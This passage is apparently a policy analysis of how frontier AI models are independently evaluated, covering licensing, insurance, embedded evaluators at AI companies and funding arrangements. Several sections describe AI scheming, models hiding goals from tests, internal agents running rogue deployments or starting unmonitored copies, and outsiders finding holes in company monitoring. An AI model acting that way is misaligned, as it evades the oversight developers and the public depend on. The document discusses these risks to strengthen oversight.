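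An earlier draft of the law would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. In a version included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from audits, including lenient ones.

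Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Connecticut's pilot, enacted as part of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), comes closest to Fathom's model. Each would-be IVO must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets it will use, according to the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). The state's consumer protection commissioner then decides which applicants to approve. Fathom, however, describes the pilot as a framework in which expert organisations check AI products against safety standards set by the state.

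Asking each private evaluator to propose its own threshold is a bit like NICE asking each external assessment group to suggest its own cost-effectiveness threshold. It may be a reasonable way to run an experiment, since there is no agreed threshold for AI. But in a regulatory market, government is supposed to make that choice, and a commissioner with few AI specialists may find it hard to reject a confidently argued proposal.

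Developers in the pilot can use their verification in court when a private person sues over an injury or property damage. They can't use it against the state attorney general, or if they behaved recklessly or misled the IVO.

The FRONTIER AI Act, still a federal bill when Kalkar and colleagues compared these measures in October 2026, would combine compulsory evaluation with licensing. They also describe a draft that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even excellent evaluators can't make a regulatory market stricter than the outcomes government chooses, so developers have a strong reason to lobby over such definitions.

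### Competing on leniency

Supporters expect competition among evaluators to improve the tests. The main objection is that evaluators might instead compete by offering tests that are easy to pass. AI Frontiers raises this objection to the FRONTIER AI Act and Connecticut's pilot, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back, are the standard warning against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that turned home loans into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American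 inquiry, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

More competition doesn't seem to have helped. In a 2011 study of corporate bonds, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

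The rating agencies are a close and worrying precedent for IVOs because they also had official approval. From 1975, American financial regulators recognised certain agencies and wrote their ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold. Banks selling bonds therefore needed a rating even if buyers doubted its quality. Congress did not give regulators a clear power to suspend or remove an agency until 2006, and even then it barred them from regulating the agencies' methods.

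The credit rating agencies were too lenient, but their models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Evaluators with no conflict of interest could make an equally serious mistake if they all relied on the same weak tests.

AI evaluators would have even fewer possible clients than the rating agencies did. If only five companies need an evaluation and one evaluator works for two of them, losing either could cost it half its income.

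#### What supporters say in reply

Supporters reply that licensing discourages lax evaluation, because an evaluator may lose one client by offending a developer but would lose all of them if it lost its licence. Freedman and Hadfield also point to financial audits, which became an expected sign of a company's credibility. Companies pay for those audits too, although Enron shows that the arrangement needs an outside inspector.

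Some of the new rules address problems that arose in credit ratings. California's ban on fees that depend on results would prevent an evaluator from being paid only if it gives a pass, but it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, and Kalkar and colleagues would have developers pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly.

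The threat of losing a licence works only if government can tell which evaluators are lax. For common harms, such as leaks of personal data, it could compare how often the models verified by each evaluator cause them. Connecticut can withdraw an evaluator's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the evaluator was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in the evaluator's methods.

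An evaluator's track record is a poor guide to how well it prevents rare disasters. Suppose that models passed by a careful evaluator have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and models passed by a careless one have a 2 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless evaluator would still have a 98% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. To tell the two evaluators apart, government would have to inspect their methods and repeat some of their tests.

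Licensing private evaluators still requires public experts, although probably fewer than an agency would need to test every model itself. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators and CAISI would develop the standards. CAISI's budget of about $10 million looks small for that work.

### Making insurers carry the risk

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An evaluator gets its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, but an insurer that misjudges one has to pay for the damage. Insurers would therefore have a reason to test models carefully, charge risky developers more and refuse to cover the worst. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, being refused cover would be much like losing a licence.

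An insurer is a better evaluator than a body with nothing at stake, at least for losses it can afford, but this works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. But an insurer with only $5 billion to lose would go bankrupt before paying the rest, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. It would have much less reason than the public to prevent the disaster.

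The 2008 crisis is a warning here too. A subsidiary of the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on securities built from the same kinds of home loans that the agencies had rated. It badly misjudged those securities even though the company's own money was at risk, and the American government had to rescue AIG.

Insurers would also pay only for harm that a court blamed on the developer, and the developer's responsibility might be hard to prove if a criminal had combined a model's advice with other help. Insurers would have little reason to publish what they learned about a model, since publishing it could help their competitors. Some may not want to insure AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude these risks from their policies, and urge governments to decide on the requests quickly.

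The two proposals could work together. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers have struggled to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk, and that IVOs could provide one. The insurer itself could then hire the evaluator, and would have good reason to avoid a lenient one.

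## The case for outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When an evaluator receives a model a few weeks before its release, the developer has already spent months training it, and the developer's staff may have used earlier versions to write code and run experiments. Supporters of embedded evaluation want outsiders to work on site during those months, with much the same computers, permissions and access to colleagues as employees have.

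### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the last copy of a model saved during training. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. A model with access to internal code and computers could start unmonitored copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, and Apollo thinks no test of a finished model could have caught it. Since January 2025, METR has made a similar case against relying on pre-release tests.

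Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose two companies use the same model internally. One monitors everything the model does and stops work when an alarm goes off, while the other monitors half of it and leaves alarms unreviewed. The second company faces much more risk, but a test of the model would give both companies the same score.

Short visits by METR staff suggest that these procedures need checking. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In another three-week exercise later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

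Testing only the finished model may miss problems, because a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. Apollo Research worries most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and people couldn't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might hide its goals less well, so signs of scheming could appear halfway through training and disappear before the end.

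Apollo wants outsiders to test these earlier checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions along the way. To see why the decisions matter, suppose a model's written reasoning mentions deceiving its graders, so the developer adds examples of more honest reasoning and trains the model again. One such fix may be sensible, but after twenty the developer may have taught the model to write reassuring things without changing what it is trying to do. The final version would look fine, and only the record of fixes would give an outsider a reason to doubt it. NICE's disclosure rule addresses a similar problem in medicine, where a company could run several trials and show only the ones with good results.

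This work needn't delay a release, since evaluators can do it while training continues, but it exposes valuable secrets. A developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. However, a new training method might take only a few sentences to describe, and an evaluator who has learned it can't be made to forget it.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to spot during training. In July 2026 its researchers wrote that nobody had yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so it wasn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also hopes to do these assessments itself. IAPS, a think tank that is not seeking a place inside the companies, supports part of the case. Its *Evaluation Awareness* found that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously. The argument about company procedures is stronger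 than the one about scheming, because it holds even if no model ever schemes.

### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the fullest completed example of this kind of assessment, and it came before the companies promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

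METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means (what harmful things they could do), the motive (whether they might try) and the opportunity (whether they could get past the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

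An evaluator with access only to released models could not have reached this conclusion with much confidence, because it depended on unreleased models and on what happened inside the companies. METR also assessed each company as a whole, so it didn't need to wait for a product launch. But it judged only the size of the risk, and no one had to make a decision based on its assessment.

The pilot also let a company leave quietly at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so a legislator would not learn from the report which of the four was weakest.

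### The promises of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made the promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken people in the field.

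More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They urged every frontier developer to embed evaluators and welcomed similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an evaluator for a week and showing it very little. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI later presented its agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

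### What the evaluators got

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made quite different arrangements. The table covers those with the most detailed public terms.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | People and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including their use in AI research | Six people, from October 2026 | Nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team |
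| Anthropic: Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | A five-year investment by both companies | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
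| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

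#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says embedded evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about twenty times CAISI's 2026 budget.

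METR's team started in October. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic gave the team's six members company computers and a place to work, as well as the access shown in the table. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR's work at Anthropic has already led to a disagreement with the company. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would take over so much AI research that progress became hard to control. METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but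 thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the same report, on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. By contrast, these reviewers worked under older terms and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer in that position can notice a weak argument but can't easily tell whether the company has left out something important.

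#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research has the most ambitious task, which is to assess whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", and Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

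Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its researchers study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff debug and improve them, but Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is the most open about the limits of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes that access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and it also had to approve the people Transluce sent. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should at least make refusals embarrassing for OpenAI.

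Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

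Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI calling this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were ongoing. Apollo and OpenAI had not settled the matter by 5 December.

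OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models, "relevant" data and access for a "first stage", which left OpenAI free to choose what to provide. Chen can therefore argue that OpenAI never promised more than it gave, though Apollo can reply that any sensible reader would have expected more. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale says the access is too narrow to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. This seems right if Meinke's description is accurate, because data from one part of one model's training could not establish that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert control during internal use.

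### Outsiders as a complement to internal teams

The developers' position is more modest than Altman's pledge. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, argued that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety work. Internal teams know their systems best, but outsiders can bring independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh look. The forum considers outside assessments most useful when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability or when its safeguards are new. They may also help where testing requires classified knowledge that the developer lacks.

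The forum has an interest in keeping control inside the companies, but much of its argument is hard to dispute. Six people from METR can't do the daily work of a developer's safety department, and they would stop being independent if they tried. Anthropic also says that embedding evaluators doesn't reduce its responsibility for its models.

The more important disagreement is over whether embedded evaluators can also replace public oversight. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter say such evaluators can't, and also want companies to be more transparent with the public and give other researchers wider access. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the American government lacks the expertise and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. But unlike a regulator, Apollo can't demand evidence or punish a company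 that withholds it, and can only complain, as it did in December.

### Access by permission

The letter's signatories set five minimum conditions, which are useful for judging how much weight these arrangements can bear:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
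- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, with only limited redactions, and should be able to speak freely to the company's board.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

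METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the last of these, but the OpenAI pilots don't, by the evaluators' own account. Before the December dispute, Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back instead of suing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much to show it next time. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get an unredacted copy of its findings. This protects Transluce against an obstructive manager, but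 less well against a decision by the company as a whole.

METR's staff acknowledge that needing good relations with the four companies influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some of their judgments. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR lists these omissions among the effects of needing the companies' cooperation, though they might just be ordinary good editing. METR still stands by its conclusions.

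Evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, denied wrongdoing and said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to justify giving outside evaluators less access. Because they are parties to the dispute, their letter can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, a contractual right to interview staff would be much less useful than it appears.

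A company that embeds several organisations should be less able to silence criticism by dropping one. OpenAI chose four but gave them mostly different questions, so if one group makes a mistake, the others may not catch it. The letter's condition would work better if at least two evaluators examined the same claim.

### From access to evidence

Giving outside evaluators access to an AI company can inform the public about safety only if the evaluators have a clear question, a method that could give an unwelcome answer, and a way to report that answer.

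Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims a developer makes about its safety. For example, to test a claim that a company's models have never attempted subversion during internal use, evaluators would need to know where staff had used the models, which of those uses the company had recorded, and how often its monitors miss bad behaviour. If the company had recorded only 60% of its internal use, finding no attempts in those records would be little evidence about the other 40%. The evaluators could then report that the claim was unproven, which is more useful to outsiders than a general statement that the company had cooperated.

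Even good access may not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the most sensitive evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Readers can't easily form their own view either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NICE's committee faced comparable uncertainty about how long Enhertu patients would live, but it had a threshold and a duty to decide, both of which an embedded evaluator lacks.

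Governments can require companies to let outsiders work inside them, rather than rely on the companies' goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. A law could give AI evaluators the same rights, whether they worked for a public agency or a licensed private firm. OpenAI could then no longer decide for itself what "employee-like" access meant.

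## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it as well as who pays it. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for its six-week assessment, but it can decline to invite Transluce back. A drug company has to pay NICE for an appraisal but can't take its drug to a more generous agency in England. NICE therefore has less to fear than Transluce from giving an unwelcome answer, even though it takes industry money.

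It helps to ask separately who supplies the money, who sets the amount, who picks the evaluator, and who can end the arrangement. Whoever sets the amount can underfund the evaluator, as governments sometimes do to agencies that displease them. Whoever picks the evaluator can look for a lenient one, and whoever can end the arrangement can punish an evaluator for being candid.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who sets the amount | Who picks the evaluator | Who can end it |
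|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-sponsored study of a drug | The company | The company and the researchers | The company | The company, usually by hiring someone else next time |
| NICE appraisal | The company, with government covering the shortfall | NICE, which has to recover its costs | Nobody, since there is only one NICE | The company can withdraw, but then gets no recommendation |
| Review by the US Institute for Clinical and Economic Review | Mainly charitable foundations | The foundations, grant by grant | The institute chooses which drugs to review | The foundations, by not renewing a grant |
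| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing and workspace | Transluce and OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement | Either, by not agreeing to further work |
| Pooled fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | AI companies, through a compulsory fee | The fund, with a public body's approval | An allocation committee | The fund or the designation body, for poor work |

### The price of an honest report

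Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from an AI developer and expects the work to last five years, so it has $10 million at stake. If it writes a favourable report, there is a 10% chance that the developer drops it and it loses the whole amount. If it writes an adverse report, the chance is 50%. The evaluator can expect to earn $9 million by being lenient and $5 million by being candid, so candour costs it $4 million. In general:

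expected cost of candour = increase in the chance of losing the client × future income from that client

The real cost would probably be smaller, because an evaluator that loses a client also doesn't have to pay for the work, and a reputation for honesty might attract other clients. But $4 million is a lot for a small research organisation to give up over one paragraph in a report.

If a third party assigns the evaluator and ignores whether its findings please the developer, the developer still pays the same $2 million a year. But an adverse report no longer changes the evaluator's chance of keeping the work, so its expected loss of revenue from reporting candidly falls to zero.

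Weaker protections would remove part of the evaluator's cost of candour. If the developer could lobby the third party and raise the chance of replacement by five percentage points, candour would cost the evaluator $500,000. If the developer still chose the evaluator but couldn't cancel the contract for three years, only the last two years' income would be at risk, and the cost would fall to $1.6 million.

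### What happens when the company controls everything

Health economists have compared company-funded studies with other studies. The largest comparison, *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022), used a registry of published studies that estimate a treatment's cost per QALY. The sample had 8,192 studies from 1976 to 2021, and drug, device or biotechnology companies had funded 2,437 of them at least in part.

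About 78% of the company-funded studies put the cost of a QALY below $50,000, compared with 65% of the others. After adjusting for disease, region, study design and other features, Xie and Zhou found that company-funded studies had about twice the odds of a result below $50,000 (an odds ratio of 2.06). The odds ratio was 2.95 for a result below $100,000 and 3.34 for one below $150,000. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these ratios overstate how much more likely company-funded studies were to report such results.

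In the 5,877 studies where the treatment worked better than the alternative and cost more, the cost per QALY was also 33% lower when a company had paid for the study. A difference of that size would lower an estimate from £45,000, which is well above NICE's range, to about £30,000, which is in the middle of it.

*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell et al., 2006) had found a similar pattern across 494 studies. Company funding roughly tripled the odds of a result below $50,000 per QALY. A later review, *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's statin, including when it was compared with a competitor's.

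None of this evidence is experimental. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to be good value, and may not publish disappointing results. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether each study had compared the drug with a sensible alternative.

However, one of their results suggests that researchers' choices matter. Company funding made a significant difference in studies built on economic models but not in studies that used patient data collected alongside a trial. Modellers have far more freedom, for example in how long they assume a drug's benefit lasts, which was the main dispute in the Enhertu appraisal. The gap also appeared among studies that the registry had scored in the upper half of its quality scale, so good technique did not solve the problem. AI evaluators also have plenty of freedom in their methods, for example in deciding what counts as success.

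These studies are good evidence against letting a company control the whole arrangement. They can't show which part of that control causes the harm, because a company that sponsors a study usually supplies the money, negotiates the budget, picks the researchers and decides whether to hire them again.

### NICE's fees

NICE separates paying the evaluator from choosing it. The government paid for NICE's appraisals until April 2019, but wanted NICE to rely less on public money. In its 2018 consultation paper *NICE's technology appraisal*, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) warned that without charges NICE would have to stop or scale back some of its work.

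NICE now charges a large company £186,100 for a standard appraisal and a small one £46,525 (*Fees for technology appraisals and highly specialised technologies*, 2024). In 2025–26, its fees came to £13.8 million, while the full cost of the work was £16.0 million (NICE, 2026). The fees made up about 15% of NICE's total funding, and the health department provided about 70%, or £64.5 million.

Many people expected that charging companies for appraisals would compromise NICE. Of the 78 responses to the consultation, 48 opposed the charges, although more than half of the respondents came from the industry and had an obvious reason to object. NHS respondents also worried that companies would expect more influence over the process. In DHSC's *NICE's technology appraisal and highly specialised technology work programmes* (2018), the government replied that NICE already managed conflicts of interest,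 and that large companies would pay at the outset whatever NICE later recommended.

The detailed rules leave companies very little bargaining power. NICE's *Charging procedure* states that NICE's relationship with the company "is not contractual" and that any conditions a company attaches to its purchase order don't apply. NICE can pause an appraisal if it hasn't received payment before the formal start. A company that withdraws after preparation for the first committee meeting is over can't get a refund.

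Small companies can pay in three instalments, with the last 10% due shortly before NICE publishes its final draft. A company that expected bad news could in theory hold back that instalment, but it is only about £4,650, and NICE could charge interest on the debt.

NICE sets the fees itself, after consulting companies, and regulations require it to recover its costs. This limits how far it can overcharge but doesn't guarantee that it will have enough money. According to pharmaphorum's *NICE to consult on inflation-busting fee increases*, NICE had a fee deficit of £2.4 million in 2022–23, partly because its fees had lagged behind inflation. In 2025–26 its costs rose while the fees stayed the same, and the government grant made up the difference.

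NICE charges drug companies for appraisals but risks almost no income by rejecting a drug, because the company can't hire another evaluator and will need NICE again for its next launch. An AI evaluator could charge developers on the same terms only if the law made evaluation compulsory or gave developers something they wanted in return.

### A common fund for AI evaluation

England nearly had a pooled fund for drug appraisals. In 2018 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry proposed financing it through a small increase in the payments that companies already made under the national medicines pricing schemes. The department would have set the extra money aside and passed it to NICE.

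DHSC refused, partly because the law allowed NICE to charge only for making recommendations. It also thought companies would dislike paying into a pool every year when most needed an appraisal only occasionally. That second objection is much weaker for frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so every large contributor would use the fund almost constantly.

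Their own proposal would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work the company's models are likely to need, with a sliding scale so that smaller firms pay less.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the body that designates evaluators but has its own governance, in which neither AI companies nor evaluators have a role. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts each year.
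3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. The first pays for evaluations and the second is a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The others cover grants for better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and the fund's own running costs. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto a repeat test.
4. Evaluators bid for work by submitting a plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, checks each bidder's expertise, security and conflicts of interest before it compares prices. If several bidders qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition. The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't pick the replacement.
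5. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. The evaluator must use certified staff and either follow its approved plan or justify the changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The administrator doesn't need to see the findings to make these payments, and Kalkar and colleagues think that seeing them could threaten its impartiality. This is a clever feature because an official who doesn't know what an evaluator concluded can't punish it for the conclusion. The protection is incomplete, though, because the committee would also consider the evaluator's performance in quality reviews, and the designation body that carries out those reviews would see the full findings.

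#### How good the precedents are

The proposal borrows its compulsory fee from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors. The law requires public companies and broker-dealers to pay the board an "accounting support fee", and those that don't pay face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget. The board has run on this money for more than twenty years, so a levy of this kind is workable.

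But the fee pays for inspecting auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board is therefore a precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning evaluators, which is the step that removes the $4 million that candour would cost an evaluator.

British financial regulation provides a better precedent for assigning evaluators. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer itself.

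American drug companies have also paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and they can't choose their reviewer either. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the industry gains influence before each renewal by negotiating targets with the FDA, including how quickly the agency will review new drugs. AI companies would probably want similar negotiations over a pooled fund, and a promise to finish every evaluation in three weeks could weaken the evaluators as much as appointing lenient staff would.

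The allocation committee would be worth capturing because it could assign lenient evaluators to the whole industry, whereas a developer that hires a lenient evaluator weakens the scrutiny of only one company. Evaluators might also go easy on a developer in the hope of selling it something else later, so Kalkar and colleagues would bar them from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Most of the bodies that the proposal needs don't exist yet.

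#### Funds that companies join voluntarily

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a fund that could start without legislation. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together, and each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for each top company. A non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

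This solves the problem of choice, because a developer that disliked a report could no longer drop the evaluator that wrote it. But the developer could still threaten the income of all the evaluators by ending its contributions.

Meta tried to solve a similar problem when it set up its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put the money, initially $130 million over six years, into a trust it can't revoke. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees have to consent before anyone ends one, so Meta can't sack a troublesome member. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped topping up the trust. An AI company could set up a trust like this now, and it would be considerably better than paying evaluators for each assessment.

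### Living on donations

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) accepts no money from manufacturers or private insurers for its reviews of specific treatments, according to its *Sources of Funding* (2026). Both industries do pay dues to ICER's policy forum. These dues make up less than 20% of ICER's revenue, and it spends them only on the forum's activities.

This leaves ICER dependent on a few foundations. In 2017 it announced a three-year grant of $13.9 million, or an average of $4.6 million a year, from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now part of Arnold Ventures (ICER, 2017). InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, puts ICER's 2019 spending at $6.7 million in its profile *Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER)*, so the grant's yearly average was equal to more than two-thirds of that spending. Arnold Ventures was still among the three funders that ICER singled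 out in 2026.

Arnold Ventures also campaigns for lower drug prices. This doesn't mean that it interferes with ICER's findings, and a foundation gains nothing financially when a drug gets a bad review. But an evaluator could worry about disappointing a donor with strong opinions, just as it could with a client. If the donor gave $4.6 million a year and an unwelcome report made it 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the report would cost the evaluator an expected $2.3 million over five years.

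Philanthropy has been important in AI evaluation because it can pay for work that no company wants and no government has yet taken on. But Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the field. It may also bring conflicts of interest. For example, Jaan Tallinn, one of the larger donors to AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. Having several donors with different views would be safer than having one, though evaluators can't always choose their donors.

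### Working for nothing

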